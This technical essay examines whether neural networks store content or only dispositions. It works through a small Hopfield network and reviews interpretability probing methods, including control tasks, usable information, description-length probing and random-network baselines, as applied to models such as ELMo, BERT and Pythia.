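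He didn't know what the chorus meant when he learned it, so the meaning can't have been in the trace from the start. On De Brigard's account, the network kept only the disposition to reactivate a certain pattern of neural activity. The network had changed in the meantime, so the pattern had new content when it returned.

The example doesn't quite refute the causal theory. Defenders of the theory could reply that De Brigard had preserved some content, the sound of the words, and added their meaning from his knowledge of English when he recalled them. The song shows that a person can recall more content than they took in, which is a problem mainly for versions of the theory on which recall can't add content.

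De Brigard's choice also helps with an objection from the philosopher Sarah Robins. The brain changes constantly, so it is hard to see how content could stay the same for years when its vehicle does not. De Brigard thinks this should make philosophers reconsider whether traces retain content at all. The objection has less force against artificial networks because their weights don't change after training, so unstable vehicles can't explain why a trained network would have only dispositions.

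### A memory made of eight units

De Brigard suggests thinking of the reactivated pattern as the state a Hopfield network settles into. The physicist John Hopfield described this kind of network in 1982. Its units all connect to one another, and each has the value 1 or −1. At every step, each unit multiplies the values of the other units by the connecting weights and adds up the results. The unit becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The steps continue until no unit changes value.

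A network of eight units is small enough to work out by hand. It will store two patterns:

A = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The weight between two units is the product of their values in A plus the product of their values in B. The full weight matrix is therefore the sum of the outer products AAᵀ and BBᵀ, with the diagonal set to zero so that no unit connects to itself. For units 1 and 3, the weight is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. For units 1 and 2, it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. For units 1 and 6, it is 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −2.

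Now give the network a damaged version of A, with the first unit flipped from 1 to −1. Unit 1 has a weight of 2 to unit 3, −2 to units 6 and 8, and 0 to all the others. Its input is therefore

2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6.

This is positive, so unit 1 changes back to 1. The table gives the inputs to all eight units and what happens in a second version of the network with A subtracted.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
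|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inputs with A and B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inputs without A | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Result | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With both patterns in the weights, the network returns to A in a single step and stays there. A simple probe for A can use A's values as its coefficients, with b = −4. When the network has settled on A, the total is 8 − 4 = 4, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.98. When it has settled on B, the total is 0 − 4 = −4, and the probability is about 0.02.

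The probe works perfectly, yet no weight belongs to A alone. A and B make the same contribution to 12 of the 28 pairs of units, which gives each of those pairs a weight of 2 or −2. Their contributions to the other 16 pairs cancel out to zero. This kind of sharing later led the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon to question whether such networks can have separate beliefs at all. We also can't tell from the weights whether someone stored A or its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed, because reversing both values in a pair leaves their product the same. The network produces one or the other depending on the cue.

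### Taking one pattern away

Deleting A means subtracting its contribution from every weight, again leaving the diagonal at zero. This changes all 28 weights, including the 16 that were zero before. The result is exactly the network that storing only B would have produced.

Given the same damaged cue, the network now settles on B's mirror image, as the last row of the table shows, because the cue agrees with the mirror image in five places and with B in three. The probe's output for A falls to about 0.02. Even an undamaged A is no longer stable, because every unit now receives an input that pushes it towards the opposite value. The network still ends on B when it is given B, or B with its first unit flipped.

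Only the deletion, which changed the weights, shows that the network was responsible for the return to A. The probe's success does not show this, because the damaged cue already had seven of A's eight values and the probe would have given it 0.88 before the network did anything. The disposition to return to A was also specific, since the deletion removed it without removing the disposition to return to B, although the two shared every weight.

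Defenders of storage and defenders of dispositions agree on every number in the example but interpret the result differently. A defender of storage can argue that the weights must have contained something about A, or there would have been nothing to subtract. A defender of dispositions can reply that the subtraction removed a response to certain cues, and that it worked only because the person doing it already knew A.

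The mirror image of B is also a small model of a false memory. Nobody stored it, but once the network reaches it, it is as stable as B itself. The rule that restored A from a damaged cue also produces this pattern, much as De Brigard says that one process produces both accurate and false memories in people.

The comparison with a language model is limited because somebody wrote A directly into this network's weights, so the network has an original state to return to. A transformer's pattern for "plays basketball" forms gradually during training and changes whenever the weights do, so the finished model may have no original to reinstate. If De Brigard's account applies to such a model, the disposition must be to produce the same pattern that the finished model produces on other occasions, rather than to return to a state from its training.

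### What this means for probes

None of these philosophers discusses probes, but their disagreement suggests how to interpret their results. If networks have only dispositions, a successful probe shows that a particular cue reactivates a particular pattern. For example, Google DeepMind's probe identified an athlete's sport from the name. On this view, the result showed that the name leads Pythia to produce a pattern it also produces for other athletes in the same sport. It did not show that anything about the sport was present before Pythia processed the name, or that a description of the same athlete would produce the same pattern.

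Better probes can't decide between this view and the view that weights store content. Both sides can accept that the weights supply the link between an invented athlete and a randomly assigned sport. Both can also accept the counting argument, because the bits it counts could just as well specify dispositions to give certain answers. They disagree about whether having the right dispositions is already a way of storing content. Some philosophers go further than De Brigard and describe traces with no content at all.

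The two views differ in how they describe a network that changes after training. Suppose engineers leave the first six layers of a model alone and retrain the later ones, so that the pattern that used to raise the score of "basketball" now raises the score of "tennis". A probe at layer 6 will still output "plays basketball" for Michael Jordan, with the same confidence as before, because its input hasn't changed. By analogy with the Beatles song, one could say the network has kept its disposition to produce the pattern, but the pattern now means something else. On the information-based account, the pattern still means basketball, because it still occurs when the name belongs to a basketball player, and the later layers now produce the wrong sport.

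## The view that decodable information is not yet represented

If engineers retrain a model's later layers, a probe may still decode "basketball" from a pattern that now makes the model output "tennis". Some philosophers and neuroscientists would not accept that such a pattern represents basketball just because it correlates with basketball players or because the same name reliably re-creates it. They also require that the system use the information, and many require that the pattern be able to misrepresent.

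### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity years before anyone probed a language model. In a typical experiment, a person lies in a scanner and looks at stripes tilted to the left or right. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the tilt from the signals in one region's voxels, then test it on other scans.

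Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that many researchers then take a further step, which they call the "decoder's dictum". If a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, the dictum goes, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They reconstruct the argument for it roughly as follows:

- A successful classifier shows that the activity carries information about what the person saw.
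- If the brain represents things in patterns of activity across many neurons, there must be some way to decode those patterns, because other parts of the brain have to do it.
- A pattern represents the information it carries, as long as the information is in a form that the brain can use.
- A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, which is roughly what a neuron does with its inputs, so the brain could probably use whatever such a classifier can extract.

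The argument depends most on its last step. Researchers already reject the dictum for powerful non-linear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could never use. Ritchie and colleagues think it is false for linear classifiers too, because these are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

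For example, most cells in V5/MT+, a brain region that specialises in visual motion, encode the direction of motion. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues tested a motion classifier on each region in 2009, it was right 86% of the time with V1 and only 65% of the time with V5/MT+. The likely reason, found in a later study, is that the direction of motion biases the signal from the early visual areas but not the signal from MT+. The classifier could exploit this bias without using anything like the neurons' own code. V1 may still represent something about motion, but the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to which region represents it best.

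Failures to decode can also mislead. In one part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons show that the cells strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at, but a classifier using brain scans could not recover the face's identity.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that decoded information can predict what people do and still be in the wrong form for the brain to act on until a later region transforms it, so such predictions don't rescue the dictum. They give more weight to experiments that test a psychological model. If people sort objects by something like the classifier's boundary, they should be quicker to sort objects whose patterns lie far from it, since those are the clear cases. Two studies found this, although Ritchie and colleagues don't think such results are conclusive yet.

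In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard (2021) call it "problematic" to use brain decoding to support claims about representation. De Brigard also defends the dispositional account of memory traces.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to artificial networks. A voxel is too coarse to show the fine arrangement of cells in V1, but a probe of a neural network can receive the same activations as the next layer. The problem of greed remains, because the probe learns its own coefficients and these need not resemble the next layer's weights. The activations may also contain information that an earlier step needed and no later step uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information.

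### Three conditions for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* offers a standard for deciding whether a probe has found a representation. It takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

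Suppose a network has to choose between "is" and "are" to continue "The man with the children". The right choice depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. In a simple network, an activation x might be −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones.

The first condition, **information**, holds if some probe's average loss on new examples is below a chosen threshold. When the right answer is certain, the loss is −log2 q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to that answer. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of sigmoid(3x) gives the right answer a probability of about 0.95, so its loss is 0.07 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

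A good score does not show which property the probe detects. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that a probe may detect a different property that happened to correlate with the intended one in its training data. For example, if every plural noun in the data ended in "s", a probe for plurals might detect only the final letter, and would then fail on "children".

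**Use.** To test the second condition, a researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property and checks whether the output gets worse. Suppose the later layers of the simple network give "are" a probability of sigmoid(4.6x) and "is" the rest. With x = −1, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of "is". If the researcher sets x to 0, the probe gives a probability of 0.5, its uncertainty rises from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, and the network's odds become even. The network was therefore using x. If the later layers had ignored x, the probe would have been just as accurate, but setting x to 0 would not have changed the output.

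In a real network, the same information may exist in several places, and the same activations usually carry information about many properties. Harding therefore makes two demands on the change. Writing h for the activations and a(h) for the changed ones, it must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers decode the property. Otherwise, the network might simply rely on another copy. The change must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties about the same, because the output could get worse after a change that happened to scramble the grammar of the whole sentence.

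The output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. If the network switched from 99% "is" to 99% "was", the change would have affected tense, so the result would not be evidence that the network uses x to track plurals.

In Harding's test, a pattern misrepresents a property if moving the probes' predictions closer to the truth, while leaving other properties alone, improves the output in a fitting way. Suppose the early layers sometimes take the number from the nearest noun. For "The man with the children", they set x to 1, and the network gives "are" a probability of 99%. When the researcher changes x to −1, the probe's probability for the true answer, "singular", rises from 0.05 to 0.95, and the network gives "is" a probability of 99%. If x had nothing to do with number, the network would not be misrepresenting the subject's number, because it would not be representing it at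 all.

Nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, so Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate to some degree. The tests also apply only to activations, so passing them does not settle whether the weights store content or hold only dispositions.

### Matching the probe to the question

These tests depend on choosing probes that resemble the later layers, but a researcher with a different question may need a different probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, distinguish decoders, which predict a property from the activations, from encoders, which predict the activations from the property. They recommend choosing between them, and deciding how complex the probe may be, according to the goal:

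| Question | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Can anything predict the property from the activations? | A decoder of any complexity |
| Which of two sets of properties better explains the activations? | An encoder |
| Where should a researcher intervene? | Either kind |
| Could the next layer easily extract the property? | A decoder that imitates the next layer |
| Does the network arrange the property in a simple structure? | Either kind, in the form that the researcher expects the structure to take |

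Successful decoding is the weakest evidence that information is represented when the decoder can be arbitrarily complex. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could identify a chair from the signals leaving the eye, even though the retina does not recognise chairs.

Researchers usually use a linear decoder to test whether the next layer could extract a piece of information. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this is only an approximation, since most steps from one layer of a language model to the next are non-linear. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the next layer could extract. This is also a problem for the decoder's dictum, and Harding accepts that the restriction to linear probes may have to be dropped in some cases.

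A decoding probe might recover a noun's number perfectly even if number accounts for only 1% of the variation in the activations. An encoding probe would show how small that share is. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) develops encoding probes for language models.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe different ways scientists use the word "representation". In the loosest sense, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses require that the information be in a usable form, or that the system actually use it. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls all decodable information "represented", but it also says researchers must show separately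 which information the system uses.

The loosest sense of representation has trouble explaining error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain region responds identically to faces and outlets. The region represents "a face or something that looks like one" if we judge only by the information it carries, so it is always right. To say that it mistakes an outlet for a face, we need a reason to count only faces as its content. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task can provide this reason. If the region helps an animal identify others of its kind, then responding to an outlet is a mistake.

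The simple network has the same problem. When x is 1 for "The man with the children", it correctly indicates that the nearest noun is plural. It is wrong only if its function is to indicate the number of the subject, and a mere cause has no such function. Similarly, when someone infers a fire from smoke made by a theatre machine, the error is in the inference rather than the smoke.

Harding takes the task and a measure of how good each output is as given, so what a pattern represents depends on which task the researcher has in mind. The choice of task matters for language models because they first learn to predict text that people wrote, including its mistakes. If people often wrote "the man with the children are", a network that gave "are" a substantial probability would be bad at grammar but good at prediction.

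Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise a harder problem. Suppose the simple network chooses the right verb except when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. We could say that it tracks the number of the subject and sometimes gets it wrong, or that it follows, without error, a more complicated rule that includes these exceptions. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, so to find misrepresentation one has to prefer the simpler description even though it is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons to prefer it, such as that simpler descriptions may predict new cases better, or that a larger system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them. Training similarly adjusts the weights after a wrong answer, but a finished model no longer receives such corrections.

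Chalmers doubts that the third condition helps determine a state's content. He thinks information and use determine content, and that the third condition is a test any good theory of content should pass.

### Does use settle the content?

On a use-based account, a state represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Geiger and colleagues discuss a puzzle that shows how far this account can be taken. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple circuit can solve the puzzle with two intermediate values. B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, B2 does the same for the facial expressions, and the circuit answers yes if B1 = B2.

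If both pairs match and a researcher changes B2 from 1 to 0, the circuit wrongly answers no. So the circuit uses B2, and it is natural to say that B2 = 1 means "the two faces have the same expression". But the last step checks only whether B1 and B2 are equal, so it would work just as well if 1 meant "different" and 0 meant "same" for both pairs. Nothing that happens after B2 can decide between these opposite interpretations. The first is right because matching faces cause B2 to be 1. Geiger and colleagues also assume from the start that the inputs represent shapes and faces and that the output represents yes or no. How the circuit uses a value such as B2 helps to fix what that value represents, but only once something else has fixed what the inputs and output represent.

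Showing that a network uses a pattern establishes that something in the pattern matters, but does not fully settle what the pattern represents. In the simple network, x = 1 could mean that there are several things, that the subject is grammatically plural, or that the next verb should be "are". Setting x to 0 makes the network worse at choosing the verb whichever of these it means.

Further evidence about the causes and effects of x can narrow this down. "The scissors" is plural even when there is only one pair, so if x is 1 for a single pair of scissors, it does not track the number of objects. "You" takes "are" even when it refers to one person, so if x is −1 when "you" refers to one person, it does not track the form of the verb. If raising x also makes the network refer back to the subject as "they", then x probably does more than select a verb.

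Appealing to both information and use is the best reply to the objection that use does not settle content. Chalmers reports that many people believe neither can give a complete theory alone. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better than theories based on information, but they often leave the content indeterminate, so theories increasingly appeal to both. A probe and an intervention together provide both kinds of evidence, which is why Chalmers finds them more convincing than a probe alone.

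Combining information and use still doesn't always settle what a pattern represents. Harding allows that if two properties always go together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them a pattern represents. Information and use can also conflict. In the retrained model, inputs about basketball players produce a pattern that makes the model say "tennis". Harding explains misrepresentation in terms of how later layers interpret a pattern, which suggests that the pattern now wrongly represents Jordan as a tennis player. But the formal test relies on probes that give the right answers. Those probes already output "basketball", so there is almost nothing to correct.

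## Does the information come from the network, the probe or the cue?

When a probe correctly outputs "basketball" for Michael Jordan, the answer may come from the probe's own training or from the cue rather than from what the network learned. This matters to every view described so far, because asking whether a network stores or re-creates some content makes sense only if the content came from the network. Researchers have developed several controls to rule out the other two sources.

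### Why containing information is not enough

By the data processing inequality, activations can't carry more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that they carry exactly as much. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a safe assumption if activations can take any value on a continuous scale. In principle, someone could then work back from the activations to the sentence. Writing S for the sentence, R for its activations and T for a label such as a word's part of speech,

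I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

The first inequality holds because the sentence determines the activations, and the second holds because the activations determine the sentence. The two amounts are therefore equal.

So it is almost trivial to say that the activations contain some piece of information. They contain each word's part of speech, but also whether the sentence has an odd number of letters. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

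They also see no reason to prefer simple probes, since a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of how much information there is. In 11 languages, they used the strongest probes they could train to compare BERT's activations with fastText word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations and to 0.39 bits given the fastText vectors.

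BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of the languages. In Turkish, probes of BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for probes of the word vectors. Perfect probes could never give this result, because BERT's activations also identify the word and so contain everything that the word's vector does. But real probes learn from limited data, and the word vectors were easier to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, rather than how much information there is.

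### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a way to measure this. The paper points out that an opponent's encrypted messages contain the opponent's plans in the ordinary sense but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

The definition starts with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts Y from X. The loss is again −log2 of the probability given to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

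I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can increase usable information, although the data processing inequality shows that it cannot increase mutual information.

For example, suppose there are only four names, all equally common. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan don't. The full name determines whether someone plays, so it carries 1 bit of ordinary information about that. Suppose also that a linear probe has a separate input for each of the four parts, "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan". The probe's totals for the two players must add up to the same number as its totals for the two non-players, because each pair of names uses all four parts once. The probe therefore can't give both players higher totals than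 both non-players. Its best strategy is to output 0.5 every time, so the usable information is 0 bits.

Next, suppose a layer computes two activations. One is 1 only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the other is 1 only when "Tim" and "Duncan" do. A linear probe can add these activations and get as close to certainty as we like. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, although the layer received only the name. More generally, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can have a lot of total information about a label but little usable information if they encode it in a very non-linear way.

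### Three boxes

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt explains the idea with three imaginary boxes. Each box takes a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Solving the puzzle means finding values for the variables that meet all the conditions. Checking an answer is easy, but as far as anyone knows, finding one can take an enormous amount of work.

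- The gold box outputs a correct answer in ones and zeros whenever the puzzle has one.
- The "unk" box does the same in the words "blep" and "fren". A coin toss decided which word means 1 when somebody built the box.
- The "id" box gives each puzzle its own serial number.

All three outputs contain enough information, in the ordinary sense, to determine the answer. But someone with the serial number still has to solve the puzzle, while someone with a string of "bleps" and "frens" only has to find out which word means 1. A probe could learn that from a few solved puzzles.

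Hewitt thinks that neural networks are often like the unk box, and proposes that a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict. This standard is generous because it doesn't require the network itself to use the information. Hewitt accepts that one could also say a book knows things in this sense.

"Easier" implies a comparison, often with a probe on the input. But subtracting one probe's score from the other's can mislead. Hewitt describes a sentence in which "record" occurs once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on word vectors has to tag both the same way, so it gets 75% of the words right. A second set of vectors encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word, and a probe on these gets 25% right. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −50 points, which hides the fact that the second set supplies exactly the information the first lacks.

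Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving one probe the baseline B and another probe both B and the activations R. They then measure how much R adds:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

In the example, the combined probe gets every word right, so the second set adds 25 points. Hewitt and colleagues also tried conditional probing on ELMo, an early language model with a table of word vectors and two further layers. By subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about the part of speech and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less of this information than subtraction suggested.

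Usable information still doesn't show where a fact came from. Suppose a linear probe had one input for each full name instead of one for each part. It could then give Michael Jordan his own coefficient, and the usable information would be 1 bit before any network had processed the name. The definition considers only the best probe in the family, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how many examples it takes to find that probe. A list of athletes in the probe would therefore count as much as a link in the network.

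### Did the probe learn the answer?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, using 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

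| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large non-linear probe can memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises many of them. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, did not reliably make the non-linear probes more selective.

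Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language, so there's no reason to penalise it. They also point out that the ideal probe for a control task is just a table that looks up each word's tag from the training data. Their objection makes sense if the goal is to measure how much information there is, but a researcher who wants to find out where the information came from needs to rule out such a table inside the probe.

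A more practical problem is that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. A probe has to recognise a word before it can memorise the word's tag, and some activations make words easier to recognise than others. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks.

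Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, presents selectivity as a standard check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it to small networks that track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On this odd-or-even task, probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97% of the time. Control probes, trained on labels from other sequences, were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

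### Linear or non-linear probes

Some researchers prefer linear probes because they can compute less on their own, while others use non-linear probes because a network may hold information in a form that no linear probe can read. *Refit the Probe* compares the two directly and shows that in some cases the choice makes little difference. Where the linear probe did well, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better (0.969 against 0.961 in one transformer layer). Where the linear probe did badly, so did the larger one (0.525 against 0.560).

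Researchers studying a network trained on moves in the board game Othello could at first read the colour of each piece only with non-linear probes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then found that linear probes worked if they predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if it belongs to that player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's turn. As with the two parts of each of the four names, neither the owner nor the turn alone determines the colour. The non-linear probes could compute the colour from both, so their success did not show that the network had computed it.

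The choice of probe matters most when the label follows a rule, as parts of speech and Othello colours do, because a powerful probe can learn the rule and apply it to new examples. No rule connects athletes' names with their sports, apart from rough patterns in the names. A powerful probe could memorise the athletes in its training data, but that would not help it with other athletes.

### How much work does the probe need?

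Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she needs very few bits.

In one version, the "online code", Alice sends the labels in batches. After each batch, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. Suppose there are 100 athletes, half of whom play basketball:

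- The first 10 labels cost 1 bit each, or 10 bits.
- A probe trained on those 10 gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. The next 30 labels cost 30 × 0.32 = 9.7 bits.
- A probe trained on all 40 gives it a probability of 0.95. The last 60 labels cost 60 × 0.074 = 4.4 bits.

The total is about 24 bits instead of 100. If the labels were coin tosses, no batch would help predict the next, and Alice would have to send all 100 bits. The same would happen if the probe had one input for each full name. Description length therefore reveals when the probe is storing a list of athletes, which usable information doesn't.

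Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, indicated that the vectors encode the real tags better, since those took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000. Accuracy alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. Voita and Titov then tried ten probe designs. On the word vectors, accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of them, while description length gave the right order for all ten.

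This control rules out the explanation that a probe succeeds only because it is large or was trained on many examples. It doesn't show that the network learned anything, because even an untrained network can make a probe's task easier.

### Did training make a difference?

The standard way to check is to put the same kind of probe on a network with the same design but random weights. Voita and Titov did this with a second version of ELMo, which kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. These are their results for parts of speech, on a different set of texts:

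| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Bits to send the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 91.3% | 462,000 |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294,000 |
| First layer, trained weights | 97.8% | 192,000 |

Most of the gain in accuracy over the word vectors appears even when the layers have random, untrained weights. Such layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which can help a probe distinguish the noun "love" from the verb. Training accounts for the rest of the gain, which is easier to see in the number of bits than in accuracy.

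Recent studies show that the problem hasn't gone away. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without the proper statistical corrections, found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper proposes a similar test for AI. Researchers should run the whole analysis on many random networks and count how often one of them scores at least as well as the trained network. With B random networks, the estimated p-value is

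p = (1 + number that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third test probed Pythia-160m, a small relative of the model in the Michael Jordan experiment, for the latitude and longitude of places. The trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

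*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network trained to design molecules. A linear probe predicting drug-likeness scored 0.586 on this network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules, so it had learned something the probe did not detect. A probe that scores about the same on trained and untrained networks is therefore not evidence for or against learning.

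Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into a small number of patterns from a large dictionary, without anyone choosing labels in advance. A language model then describes the texts in which each pattern is active, and researchers test how well the description predicts new cases. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Versions of the models with random weights often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced the word vectors with fresh random numbers at every occurrence of a word.

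Heap and colleagues did find that patterns in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens than patterns in random networks, where a typical pattern was active for only one or a few tokens at every depth. A pattern that is active whenever the word "basketball" occurs is easy to describe, but an untrained network can have one too. A pattern that is active for athletes whose names have nothing in common except their sport would be much better evidence of learning.

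### Did the cue give it away?

Another control is to train a probe on the input instead of the network's activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will get a question right. It also trains one probe on the words in the prompt and another on only the prompt's length. If hard questions tend to be long, a probe that only detects length could seem to detect the model's own difficulties.

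*Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* found a related problem in networks that combine several uncertain signals. The researchers could use the hidden layers to decode the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach. But the networks hadn't compressed their inputs in the way such reasoning requires. They came closer to passing the inputs on in a new form.

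For language models, the usual comparison is with the word vectors. This is a good test of what the later layers add, but not of what the whole network has learned, because training sets the word vectors too. In the test with places, the word vectors of Pythia-160m accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The letters in "Paris" don't reveal where the city is, so much of that 45% must come from training. A researcher who subtracts all 45% is therefore counting part of the network as part of the cue.

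*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses the same boundary, counting information as "emergent" only if it comes from the trained layers and not from the word vectors. That suits a question about what the layers compute. If the question is what the network stores, however, the word vectors are part of the network, and the right comparison is a network in which both the layers and the word vectors are random.

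The last control is to test the probe on people, places or words that were not in its training data. Testing on new sentences isn't enough, because most of their words will have appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible score on their control task is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some correct guesses. If every test word were new, a probe that had memorised all the training words would do no better than chance. Testing on new names therefore rules out a memorised list, but not the use of patterns among names. If many players in one sport come from the same country, a probe could do fairly well from surnames alone.

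### The Michael Jordan probe

Google DeepMind's probes for athletes' sports do well on most of these controls. The trained probe passed the test on new athletes, and the probe made from the network's own weights could not have memorised any athletes because it was never trained. When the team used this untrained probe in place of everything the network does with the name from layer 16 onwards, accuracy on the selected athletes fell only from 100% to 98%.

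The poor result after layer 1 serves as an input baseline. At that point, the activations at the end of a name are roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its parts. If surnames alone indicated the sport, a linear probe should have found it there. The team then replaced each attention head's output from layer 2 onwards with its average, so that the later layers could no longer bring in specific information from other tokens. With this change and the probe made from the network's weights, accuracy was still 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% with more layers included. The link between name and sport must therefore come mainly from the MLP weights in those layers.

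Another check would be to probe a Pythia with random weights. The probe might memorise the names in its training data more easily, much as random layers helped with parts of speech. But on new names it should do no better than patterns in the names allow, because nothing in random weights connects Michael Jordan with basketball.

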